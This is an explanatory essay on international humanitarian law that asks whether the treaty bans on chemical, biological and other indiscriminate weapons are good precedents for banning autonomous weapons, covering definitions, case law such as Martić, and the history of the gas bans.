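# Autonomous weapons and the ban on indiscriminate weapons in the law of war

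## The rules that protect civilians, and what an autonomous weapon is

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight. Some of its treaties ban chemical weapons, landmines built to go off when a person comes near, and cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over an area. Since 2014, states have met at the United Nations to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Campaigners who want a treaty against autonomous weapons often cite the earlier bans as precedents. Whether those precedents fit depends on what IHL already requires of any attack and which weapons count as autonomous.

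IHL has two main sources. Treaties bind the states that join them. Customary law, the rules that states follow and accept as law, binds all states. The main treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Several military powers, including the United States, have not joined it, but they are still largely bound by the same rules through customary law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL and publishes influential but non-binding interpretations of it. Its casebook explains that the Protocol's rules on attacks also exist in customary law, and that the customary rules apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The overlap is incomplete, and where the Protocol requires more than customary law, the United States is bound only by customary law.

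### One attack, rule by rule

Suppose an officer wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar. The radar sits on a truck at the edge of a village, four soldiers operate it, and a family lives in the farmhouse next door.

The first rule is distinction. Article 48 of the Protocol requires the warring parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. The officer may aim at the radar and its crew, but not at the farmhouse or the family.

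Combatants are, broadly, the members of a party's armed forces. The Protocol defines everyone else as a civilian, including a farmer who sells the crew milk and a worker in an ammunition factory, even though the factory itself is open to attack. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Applying that exception can require knowing a person's motives. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper, gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Attacking the thief may be lawful during the theft if the thief means to help the enemy, but it is unlawful if the thief acts for personal gain. When a person's status is in doubt, the Protocol presumes that the person is a civilian.

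Under the Protocol, an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A working enemy radar contributes by its nature. A farmhouse does not, but it can become a military objective by use if troops move in, and it can cease to be one when they leave. A hill may qualify by location, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross may qualify by purpose. Because nearly any object can become a military objective, the drafters could not simply write a list.

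Suppose the officer's first shot damages the radar and badly wounds two of the crew, while a third soldier walks out to surrender. The officer may not attack these three because they are *hors de combat*, "out of the fight", a status that covers anyone who has surrendered, been captured, or been left defenceless by wounds or sickness. The fourth soldier, running for a machine gun, remains a lawful target. Someone has to judge correctly who is out of the fight, and there is no single agreed way to surrender. The ICRC notes that some states treat a white flag as a surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, treat it as a request to talk.

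Even if the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids the officer to attack when the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The law gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and the ICRC concedes that the comparison inevitably depends on subjective value judgements. If the radar protects an entire front on the eve of an offensive, the officer may accept a greater risk to the farmhouse than if the fighting has moved elsewhere. Proportionality depends on what the officer could expect when planning and launching the attack, so civilian deaths do not by themselves prove a violation, and a reckless attack that happens to hurt nobody may still violate the rule.

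Finally, the officer must take precautions, which means doing everything practicable to spare civilians:

- checking that the object really is a military radar;
- choosing a weapon and a time of day that put the family at less risk;
- giving warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it;
- striking a different radar if that would bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians;
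- calling the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

IHL also prohibits indiscriminate attacks and indiscriminate weapons, which have their own legal tests. All these duties fall on people, and in this example the person who bears them knows which truck it is, which road it is on, and which house it is next to.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

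The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American military policy, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has activated it, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The ICRC similarly defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage (apply force to) one or more targets "without human intervention". Both definitions depend on what the human does. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the American categories are based mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, not on how advanced the technology is.

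The American directive may change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The 2023 wording remains a common reference point, and researchers writing in November 2026 still used it as their model of the usual definition.

The officer in the radar example could instead use a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it detects something to hit. Before the mission, somebody loads it with a target profile, a general pattern of sensor readings. In this case, the pattern is the radio signal that a certain type of enemy radar gives off. For other weapons, it might be a shape, a heat signature, a sound, a weight, or a speed and direction of travel. The officer sets the search area and time limit, then launches the munition.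 Activation is the moment after which the system needs no further human action to strike. From then on, the munition's software compares its sensor readings with the profile, and the munition dives when the match is close enough.

"Selecting" a target means only this match. According to the ICRC, a human always makes the decision to launch the attack, even though some proponents describe such systems as making a decision. But the human gives up knowledge of the particulars. The officer with the loitering munition knows what type of radar it will strike and in what area, but does not choose, and probably will not know, which radar will trigger the strike, when, or who will be standing beside it.

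A guided missile that the officer fires at one chosen truck is semi-autonomous, even if the missile steers itself all the way. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the think tank CNAS, a person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likens semi-autonomous weapons to today's precision-guided weapons.

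The American directive also treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has chosen a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A whole model of tank is too general to count. Similarly, according to a UN transcript of the international talks, a system that itself determines which objects to strike within a category or class falls within the characterisation of autonomous weapons that the states' experts agreed on in September 2026.

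Some systems commonly called autonomous or "AI" weapons fall outside the definition. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because an operator watches through its camera and decides what to hit. Nor is a weapon whose autonomy is limited to navigation or to locking on to a target that a person has already defined. Software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets to a commander is also outside the definition, although it may influence who dies more than many autonomous weapons do. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting, describes Sentry Tech, an automated gun whose sensors detect and identify people at a defended site. The gun is not autonomous, because an operator at a distant control station receives the alert and fires by remote control. It would become autonomous if its makers allowed it to fire on the alert alone.

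### Weapons already in use

Many militaries have used autonomous weapons for decades, mostly to defend against objects that move too fast for people to deal with one by one. Close-in weapon systems, for example, are rapid-firing guns that protect ships from incoming missiles. A radar detects and tracks the missile, and in automatic mode the system aims and fires by itself, though a human supervisor can stop it.

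Participants in the 2016 meeting heard about the Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system (C-RAM), which protects bases on land. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to work out the zones in which the system may fire. The rounds destroy themselves to reduce the danger from those that miss. One speaker said there had been no reports of collateral damage in eleven years, but another said that Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as potential threats.

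Loitering munitions that search for radars apply the same principle to attack, and the area they search can be large. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed and tested one against mobile missile launchers, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System. It could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for anything that matched its library of approved targets. CNAS reports that the Defense Department never fielded it because department leaders judged the risk of unintended strikes too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer.

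Sensor-fuzed munitions are a borderline case. The American CBU-105 is a bomb that glides to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small warheads, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to find and attack an armoured vehicle by itself. US forces used it in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CNAS lists it among the weapons the Defense Department considers semi-autonomous, because a person chooses the group of vehicles beforehand. The ICRC lists sensor-fuzed munitions as autonomous, because no person chooses the individual vehicle. The two bodies disagree despite having almost identical definitions, which suggests that the hard question is how specific a human's choice of target has to be.

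A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence, including machine learning, in which software derives its own rules for recognising things from large numbers of examples. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, lay anchored in deep water and listened with sonar. It ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it heard a hostile submarine. A landmine that explodes under a footstep is simpler. Its sensor is a pressure plate and its target profile is a weight. The ICRC calls such mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. The American directive does not apply to mines, although they fit its definition.

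Armed forces have so far tightly restricted their use of these weapons, except for mines. According to the ICRC, they generally use them only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The ICRC also says militaries are investing in offensive uses and a broader range of targets.

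### The dispute over breadth

The definition covers landmines and ships' missile defences, and some experts consider it too wide. At the 2016 meeting, participants objected that it included existing weapons that states regard as lawful, which made it a poor basis for regulation. The ICRC replied that all these weapons raise the same core legal question of whether they can select and attack targets within the rules in the circumstances their users intend. There was also no obvious way to narrow the definition, since all three speakers on the subject said that no clear boundary separates an "automated" weapon from an "autonomous" one.

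Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the standard definition is so broad that, read literally, it covers combat dogs, and even a propaganda chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and "engages" them in conversation. But they are more critical of the alternatives, which they call demanding definitions. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared in the same document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It has since replaced that text with a less strict one. Taddeo and Blanchard's 2022 definition requires an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and that may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could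 lawfully use a weapon that rewrites itself in this way, since nobody could test it properly or foresee what it would strike. The definition itself would therefore settle whether autonomous weapons are lawful.

That objection seems right where the question is whether autonomous weapons can comply with IHL. A definition used for that question has to leave the answer open, and the broad one does. But under the broad definition, any claim about autonomous weapons in general has to hold for the ship's gun and the CAPTOR mine as well as for a future machine that hunts soldiers through a city. Anyone making a claim only about such future machines has to say so.

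### The argument from precedent

Those who appeal to the earlier treaties do not all want the same thing. The ICRC, for example, draws lessons from the rules on mines and cluster munitions, but asks states to prohibit only certain autonomous weapons and to restrict the rest. In its simplest and most sweeping form, the argument from precedent runs as follows:

1. The law of war forbids weapons that cannot discriminate between military targets and civilians.
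2. States banned chemical weapons, anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions because those weapons cannot discriminate.
3. Autonomous weapons cannot discriminate.
4. Therefore states should ban autonomous weapons by treaty too.

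## When a weapon itself, and not only its use, is indiscriminate

The argument from precedent begins with weapons that cannot discriminate. IHL does forbid such weapons, but Additional Protocol I reaches them indirectly, through a definition of unlawful attacks. Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, of which there are three kinds:

- (a) attacks that "are not directed at a specific military objective";
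- (b) attacks whose method or means of combat "cannot be directed at a specific military objective";
- (c) attacks that use a method or means of combat whose effects "cannot be limited as required by this Protocol".

"Means" of combat are weapons, and "methods" are ways of using them. A closing phrase requires that all three kinds of attack, as a result, be of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians or civilian objects without distinction.

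A soldier who fires a rifle round a corner into a busy street without looking makes an attack of kind (a). The fault is entirely the soldier's, since the same rifle could have hit a single enemy combatant. Kinds (b) and (c) depend on what the weapon can do, and lawyers derive two tests for the weapon itself from them. A weapon fails the aiming test if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective. It fails the effects test if its users cannot keep its effects within legal limits, even when it lands exactly where they aimed it.

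Townley (2017), in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards*, gives examples of both indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate use. A bomb hung from a drifting balloon is indiscriminate in itself because nobody can aim it, and so is a biological weapon because nobody can control its effects. An artillery shell can be aimed, but a crew that fires it blindly is using it indiscriminately. Townley, a former legal adviser at the US mission to the United Nations, complains that public debate has lost these distinctions. Politicians and officials now call an attack indiscriminate because it killed many civilians or involved a weapon with a bad reputation, such as an unguided bomb. The legal definition is narrower, and whether an attack meets it often depends on what the attacker was aiming at, which outsiders seldom know.

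The diplomatic conference adopted Article 51 by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it, arguing that the complexity of paragraph 4 would hamper a country defending itself against an invader, but later joined the Protocol without a reservation to the article. The ICRC's study of customary law repeats the three-part definition as Rule 12. According to the commentary on that rule, *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, no state has officially proposed a different definition.

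The United States accepts the substance too, although it has not joined the Protocol. Just Security's essay *The Prohibition on Indiscriminate Attacks* cites several official documents that show this. In 1992 the United States and Jordan told a UN committee that all three kinds of attack are war crimes. In 1994 the United States told the International Court of Justice that indiscriminate attacks are unlawful, including those with weapons that "are not or cannot be directed at a military objective".

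Rule 71 of the ICRC study extends the ban on indiscriminate attacks to weapons, prohibiting the use of those that are "by nature indiscriminate". Boothby, in *Differences in the Law of Weaponry When Applied to Non-International Armed Conflicts*, agrees that this prohibition applies equally in civil wars and wars between states.

The effects test is somewhat less settled than the aiming test. In its commentary on Rule 12, the ICRC traces Rule 71 to the aiming test but writes that the reasoning behind the effects test "begs the question as to what those limitations are". An attack is unlawful if its effects exceed the legal limits, but Article 51(4) does not set out those limits. The 1980 UN protocol on mines and its 1996 revision omit the effects test from the definition, and the 1996 text puts the proportionality rule in its place. To fill the gap, the ICRC relies on state practice, which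 points to weapons whose effects are uncontrollable in time and space and likely to strike soldiers and civilians alike. In a position paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) treats both tests as prohibitions on weapons and warns that some machine-learning systems might fail them.

### What "by nature" means

Any weapon can hit civilians if its user is careless or malicious enough, so a law that banned weapons for that reason alone would ban even rifles. A law that allowed every weapon that could hit only soldiers in some setting would ban hardly anything, because almost any weapon, however crude, would do so if soldiers were the only people for miles around.

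The usual compromise between these extremes is to judge a weapon by how it performs in its normal or expected use, meaning the circumstances for which a state designs, buys and plans to use it. This standard comes from the drafting history of Article 36 of the Protocol, which requires states to examine whether a new weapon would be lawful. A state reviewing a weapon does not have to foresee every possible misuse. By the same reasoning, it should not be able to justify the weapon by imagining a target that its forces will never meet.

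The American test is harder to fail. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, which Townley quotes in its 2015 edition, defines a weapon as inherently indiscriminate if its use "necessarily violates the principles of distinction and proportionality", meaning that its use is "expected to be illegal in all circumstances". The manual adds that few weapons have ever met this description. Townley explains why with the example of a military barracks in a desert, with no civilians for miles. Most weapons could lawfully be used to attack it, so they are not inherently indiscriminate.

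Experts have had the same argument about superfluous injury, a separate ground for prohibiting weapons that covers harm to combatants beyond what any military purpose needs. At a conference in Lucerne in the 1970s, a British military lawyer proposed that a weapon should be unlawful only if it "inevitably" caused such harm, while others thought it enough that the weapon did so in its "normal" use. Greenwood, in *The Law of Weaponry at the Start of the New Millennium*, doubts that the Protocol's reference to weapons "of a nature" to cause superfluous injury settled the matter. He thinks states are unlikely in practice to regard a weapon as unlawful if they can plausibly point to a significant range of cases in which it does not cause such harm. If states treat indiscriminate weapons the same way, the two standards are closer than they look, because a weapon with a substantial lawful role would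 escape the ban under either one, and a single contrived example of lawful use would not be enough.

Japan's balloon bombs fail under either standard. In the winter of 1944–45, Japan released about 9,000 hydrogen balloons and relied on high-altitude winds to carry their explosive and incendiary bombs across the Pacific. The crews had no target more specific than North America. One of the bombs killed a woman and five children at a picnic in Oregon. It is difficult to think of a realistic military objective that anyone could have attacked with one of these balloons.

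The V-2 is a closer case. Germany fired this ballistic missile at London and Antwerp in the last year of the Second World War. Its crews could aim it at a city but not at a particular factory or barracks. Greenwood writes that very few weapons have been too inaccurate for lawful use, but that the V-2 and the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb, "probably" were. That caution is reasonable because an army camped across a wide desert might have been a large enough target. Under the American test, that possibility could be enough to make the missile lawful. Under the normal-use standard it should not be, because Germany used the V-2 mainly against cities.

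Writers disagree about which rule Iraq broke when it fired Scud missiles at Israeli and Saudi cities in 1991. Greenwood regards the attacks as the misuse of a weapon that Iraq could have aimed. Just Security takes the same view, and quotes a 2022 US Navy handbook that lists the Scud attacks under kind (a), attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. Crimes of War counts the Scud among weapons that cannot be directed at specific military objectives, which would put the attacks under kind (b). Neither side addresses the size of the target. A missile may be accurate enough to hit a large airfield but not a single ministry building, so whether its users can direct it depends on the intended target.

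Biological weapons raise a different problem, which better aim does not solve. Suppose an aircraft sprays a contagious disease over Townley's desert barracks and nowhere else. The attack is accurate, but infected soldiers go on leave, and medical staff and families catch the disease from them. To illustrate the effects test, the ICRC commentary borrows the example of biological weapons from a US Air Force pamphlet, because their effects escape the control of whoever launches them. Agents that do not pass from person to person, such as anthrax, are a less clear case. The Navy handbook gives chemical weapons as another example, though gas disperses and an epidemic may not.

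Incendiary weapons are an intermediate case. Townley points out that fire can burn out of control, but that users can also choose places where its effects will stay limited. This is a reason to restrict where armed forces use incendiaries, but not much of a reason to call them indiscriminate by nature.

Most disputes in modern wars concern ordinary, rather inaccurate weapons used in crowded places. The ICRC's *Principles and rules of international humanitarian law* (2020) mentions unguided rockets, mortars, air-dropped bombs and much artillery, which are difficult to direct at one objective and, in a town, run a high risk of striking soldiers and civilians without distinction. Even so, the ICRC accepts that IHL does not prohibit the use of explosive weapons in populated areas as such. A barrage of unguided rockets may be lawful against a tank column in a desert but unlawful against a headquarters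 in a city. Legal writers usually handle the second case under kind (a) or (b), on the ground that the attackers could not aim the weapon in the circumstances. That judgment depends on the range and the surroundings as well as the weapon's properties.

### The rockets fired at Zagreb

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) examined such a case in detail after charging Milan Martić, the president of a breakaway Serb territory, with war crimes and crimes against humanity. Croatia launched an offensive against the territory on 1 May 1995, and on the following two days Serb forces fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb, the Croatian capital, on Martić's orders.

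In the ICTY's *Rule 61 Decision* (1996), a preliminary review of the charges, the judges acknowledged that no formal provision banned cluster bombs at the time. But they held that IHL limits the choice and use of weapons even against a legitimate target, and cited the aiming test as one of those limits.

The 2007 trial judgment describes the M-87 Orkan as an unguided rocket with a maximum range of 50 kilometres. Each rocket that hit Zagreb carried 288 bomblets with 420 pellets apiece, or about 121,000 pellets in total. The rocket ejects the bomblets 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground. They spread over about two hectares and explode on impact, and each pellet can kill within ten metres.

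The larger problem was that the Serb forces could not precisely control where those two hectares would be. The Orkan becomes less accurate with distance, and at maximum range it can miss by about 1,000 metres in any direction. The forces fired from 47 to 51 kilometres away, so a rocket aimed at a government building could have opened anywhere over a circle of about three square kilometres.

A Serb army report named the Ministry of Defence, the Presidential Palace and the airport as targets for the first day. Of these, the attack hit only the airport, where one bomblet landed in a car park. Other bomblets struck the city centre and a school. Five people died in the first attack and two in the second, and 214 were injured. Almost all the victims were civilians, though seven of the injured were not, and one of the dead was a police officer who was defusing a bomb.

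Martić's lawyers argued that Zagreb contained military targets, but the judges called this irrelevant. They found that the Orkan could not hit specific targets, because of its characteristics and "the firing range in this specific instance". Because the weapon was indiscriminate and Martić knew its effects, they inferred that he had wilfully made the civilian population the object of attack. The appeals chamber upheld these findings in 2008. It also held that the Orkan was indiscriminate whether or not his forces had another artillery system available.

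The trial judges in *Martić* wrote, without qualification, that the Orkan "is an indiscriminate weapon", but they based this on its characteristics and the distance from which it was fired, and they immediately went on to discuss its use in densely populated areas. They also described its primary military use as attacking soldiers and armoured vehicles, and gave no reason to think that it could not do so lawfully in open country. *Martić* is therefore better authority for the point that a weapon can fail the aiming test at a particular range and in a particular place than for a general ban on the Orkan. On this point, the tribunal convicted Martić of attacking civilians, not of using a prohibited weapon, and treated the rocket's properties as evidence of that crime.

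### The Court's opinion on nuclear weapons

In 1996, at the UN General Assembly's request, the International Court of Justice gave an opinion on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The Court found no treaty or customary rule that comprehensively banned them, so it turned to the general principles of IHL. It held that one of these principles, which it called "intransgressible", is that states must never use weapons that are incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets.

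The phrase needs interpretation, because a rifle cannot tell a civilian from a soldier either. The Court must have meant a weapon that people cannot use in a way that distinguishes between the two.

The Court did not decide whether nuclear weapons are inherently indiscriminate. Britain had argued that a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas, or against troops in a sparsely populated area, might cause comparatively few civilian casualties. The judges replied that the states defending such limited use had not specified the circumstances that would justify it, or shown that it would not escalate. They found nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law but did not conclude that their use would break it in every circumstance. By seven votes to seven, with the president's casting vote, the Court concluded that the use of nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but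 it could not reach a definite conclusion about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

Judge Rosalyn Higgins dissented from that conclusion, partly because the Court had stated its principles without applying them step by step. She proposed a narrower test, under which a weapon is unlawful in itself if its users cannot target it solely at a military objective. Civilian deaths near the target would not make the weapon indiscriminate, but they would count in judging whether each attack was proportionate. She also observed that the term "nuclear weapons" covers devices with different effects, so one might fail the test and another pass.

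Her test usefully separates the question about the weapon from the question about each attack, but it is weak on effects. If somebody delivers a contagious disease precisely to a barracks, the epidemic that follows is arguably collateral harm, so lawyers would have to judge the epidemic under the proportionality rule instead of the effects test used now. That rule may be enough to make almost every such attack unlawful, a conclusion few lawyers would dispute, but the effects test reaches it more directly.

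### Whether the rule needs a treaty

Views differ on what follows if a weapon fails one of the tests. On one view, its use is immediately unlawful. On the other, the general rule only guides states towards agreements, and a weapon becomes unlawful when a treaty or a specific customary rule prohibits it. ICIP's *IHL and the use of explosive weapons in populated areas* (2016) suggests that some military commanders may take a position like the second, considering no type of explosive weapon unacceptable in itself in a city unless a treaty bans it. The ICRC study records that states are divided in the same way over superfluous injury.

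Requiring an agreement has some merit, because the tests are vague, the standard of normal use is open to argument, and each government judges its own weapons. A state that gives up a weapon because of its own reading of Rule 71 has no assurance that its enemies will read the rule the same way.

The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court also supports this view, at least for criminal trials. It makes using "inherently indiscriminate" weapons in a war between states a war crime, but only if the weapons are subject to a comprehensive prohibition and listed in an annex. The states that negotiated the statute did not agree on an annex, and states have since added particular weapons by amendment instead.

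Courts have applied the general rules to weapons without waiting for treaties. The International Court of Justice found no specific ban on nuclear weapons and then tested them against general principles, which would have been pointless if those principles could not prohibit anything by themselves. The ICTY did much the same with the Orkan. Greenwood writes that if nobody can use a weapon in a way that discriminates between military targets and civilians, the principles of IHL "render it unlawful". Even the American manual, which sets a demanding test, includes a category of inherently indiscriminate weapons that does not require a treaty for each one.

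The better view is that the rule works without a treaty. The difficulty is finding weapons that it catches. The ICRC study's commentary on Rule 71 lists those that states and others have cited as indiscriminate in some or all contexts:

- chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and poison;
- anti-personnel landmines, other mines and booby-traps;
- cluster bombs and incendiary weapons;
- explosives released from balloons;
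- V-1 and V-2 rockets, Scud missiles and Katyusha rockets, which are unguided rockets fired in salvos;
- techniques for modifying the environment.

The study found agreement that some of these weapons are prohibited, but not enough to conclude that all of them violate the rule. It also lists separate customary bans on poison, biological weapons and chemical weapons, all of which are covered by treaties too. The balloon bomb and the V-2 are perhaps the best candidates for weapons prohibited by the general rule alone, but both were obsolete long before anyone compiled the list. There is therefore very little evidence that the rule alone has led states to withdraw a useful weapon.

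This helps explain why opponents of a weapon seek treaties even when they believe it is already unlawful. Greenwood describes this happening with lasers designed to blind soldiers. Some lawyers thought the rule against superfluous injury already prohibited them, while others asked how blinding could be unnecessary suffering when the alternative weapons killed. Opponents of the lasers sought a specific ban without waiting for this question to be settled, and obtained one in 1995.

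A treaty can also prohibit more than the general rules do. Greenwood notes that several weapons treaties forbid even some uses that might not have violated the underlying principle. Boothby adds that states drafted the main modern ones as arms control agreements, which cover possession as well as use. So a treaty banning a weapon does not prove that the weapon was indiscriminate by nature. States may have banned it for another reason, or because the harm from its usual uses outweighed the benefit of its lawful ones.

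Townley argues that if governments cannot offer clearer rules for judging attacks, pressure will grow to ban whole classes of weapons as inherently indiscriminate, including some with "wholly appropriate uses". He compares such bans with the treaties on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, but takes no position on whether those treaties were desirable.

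## Why chemical and biological weapons were banned

According to the argument from precedent, states banned chemical weapons because such weapons cannot discriminate. The Guide to Humanitarian Law, a reference work from Médecins Sans Frontières, similarly calls chemical, biological and nuclear weapons "indiscriminate, by nature". Four agreements on chemical and biological weapons can be used to check this explanation, because each includes some account of the states' reasons. They are the Hague declaration of 1899, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

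### The Hague declaration and the First World War

In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, adopted at a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, states agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The only reason the text gives is that the signatories were "inspired by the sentiments" of the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which had banned small explosive bullets. The 1868 reasoning, which Greenwood reprints, is that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and that disabling soldiers is enough to achieve this. Weapons that uselessly worsen the suffering of disabled men, or make their death inevitable, therefore go too far. The premise about the aim of war also supports the rule of distinction, but the conclusion concerns harm to wounded soldiers, which lawyers now call superfluous injury.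 An introductory note to the *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* adds a second source for the ban, the much older customary rule against poison.

Greenwood writes that Russia, which had called the conference, wanted to limit new weapons partly because of their cost, though humanitarian concerns were prominent in the debates. Captain Alfred Mahan, an American naval delegate, was unimpressed and observed that people had always denounced new weapons as barbaric.

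The declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and it stopped binding them if a state outside it joined the fighting. It also covered only projectiles, and near Ypres in April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it over the Allied lines.

Gas released in this way drifts with the wind. Chlorine is heavier than air, so it flowed along the ground and settled in trenches. If the wind turned, it could blow back over the troops who had released it, as happened to the British at Loos later that year. Gas shells reduced this problem because gunners could aim them at a chosen battery, and the wind carried the gas only from where they landed. Chlorine usually thins out within minutes or hours, but mustard gas, an oily liquid, could contaminate ground for days or weeks and burn anyone who crossed it, including farmers returning home.

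Gas therefore has mixed results on the two tests for indiscriminate weapons. A cloud released upwind of a village does badly on the aiming test, while a gas shell fired at an isolated artillery battery does about as well as any other shell of the period. Mustard gas does worse than chlorine on the effects test, but both weaken with time and distance, and a commander with a weather report can roughly estimate where they will spread. Greenwood calls poison gas "cruel and often indiscriminate", and "often" seems accurate because the results depend on the gas and how it is used.

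Most surviving figures for gas casualties cover soldiers. The Trench's essay *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* gives the official British count of 180,983 soldiers gassed, of whom no more than 6,062, or 3.3 per cent, died. A 1935 American article put the death rate among US gas casualties at two per cent, against 24 per cent for soldiers wounded by bullets or shrapnel. There is no equally authoritative total for civilians. Opponents of gas blamed drifting clouds for "innumerable civilian casualties", and documents declassified later showed that the official statistics had left out whole categories of victims.

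Defenders of gas used such figures to present it as a humane weapon that wounded more than it killed. The figures make it hard to explain the ban by superfluous injury alone, since gas did not make death inevitable and shrapnel was deadlier. Opponents replied that gas made its victims suffer more than was needed to put them out of action. Nobody at the time had statistics on the long-term effects of gas.

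### The narrower rule that states rejected

In the winter of 1921–22, the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan discussed poison gas at a naval conference in Washington. Their experts reported that states could not restrict research into new gases, or the manufacture of gases that industry also needed. They thought the only workable limit was to ban the use of gas "against cities and other large bodies of noncombatants", as states might do with high explosives. Armies could still use it against enemy forces.

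The delegates rejected this rule, which was based on protecting civilians. On the day the experts reported, the American delegate Elihu Root proposed a complete ban on using gas in war, and the conference adopted it with minor changes. According to The Trench, the American delegation used public opinion at home to overrule its own experts. An advisory committee to the delegation had classed gas with poisoning wells and spreading disease. The US Navy's General Board feared that gas might become efficient enough to "endanger the very existence of civilization".

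Fear for civilians was one reason for the ban. Strategists such as Giulio Douhet in Italy and Billy Mitchell in the United States were already proposing to drop gas from aircraft, and others imagined raids that would empty whole cities. But in the article on gas, the delegates justified the prohibition only by saying that the "general opinion of the civilized world" had "justly condemned" the use of gas and that earlier treaties had already forbidden it.

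The Washington treaty never entered into force, but the negotiators of the Geneva Protocol reused its wording on gas in 1925 and extended the ban to "bacteriological methods of warfare". The Protocol's preamble cites the same public condemnation and does not mention civilians. The Protocol did not forbid states to make or store these weapons. The Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that it also let them use gas in reprisal against a state that had used it first.

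Later authorities have described the motive differently. The ICRC's *Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, a commentary from its study of customary law, states that the rule against superfluous injury "originally motivated" the 1925 ban on chemical and biological weapons. Its footnote cites Australian, French and German military manuals written decades after the ban, but nothing by the negotiators.

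In a passage of its nuclear weapons opinion that the ICRC quotes, the International Court of Justice observed that humanitarian law prohibited certain weapons very early, either "because of their indiscriminate effect on combatants and civilians" or because they caused combatants unnecessary suffering. The Court did not say which reason applied to which weapons, so its opinion does not really contradict the ICRC study. Neither examined the negotiations of 1925 closely. The treaty texts are better evidence, and from 1899 to 1925 they point to poison, the suffering of soldiers and public abhorrence.

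Abhorrence of these weapons is hard to break down into specific reasons. Greenwood warns that many societies have deep taboos about certain ways of inflicting harm, and that states have treated some weapons as especially horrific without seriously comparing them with others. Anyone who objects to gas for several reasons, including what it might do to a city, can sign a text that condemns it in general terms. This makes it impossible to rule out harm to civilians as a motive, but equally hard to show that it was decisive.

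### Why germs are different

Biological weapons fit the argument from precedent much better than chemical weapons do. A gas thins out after it is released, but a contagious disease multiplies, so the outbreak may be larger a month later and a hundred miles away than it was at the start. Because symptoms take days to appear, carriers may travel before anyone knows an attack has happened. Even a perfectly aimed release, like the one over the desert barracks, therefore fails the effects test.

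When President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969, he cited their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and the danger of global epidemics. His decision helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention three years later. The Convention's preamble gives less specific reasons. It calls the use of such weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind" and presents the treaty as part of a larger disarmament effort.

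Even here the ban covers more than the effects test requires. The Convention also covers toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, such as botulinum toxin. Toxins do not reproduce or pass from person to person, so in this respect they behave like chemicals. Anthrax does not normally spread between people either, although its spores can persist in soil for decades. After British scientists tested anthrax bombs on the Scottish island of Gruinard during the Second World War, the government kept the public off the island until 1990. The Convention's parties undertake never to develop, produce or stockpile any of these agents for hostile purposes, regardless of how far they spread.

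### A weapon that discriminates and is still illegal

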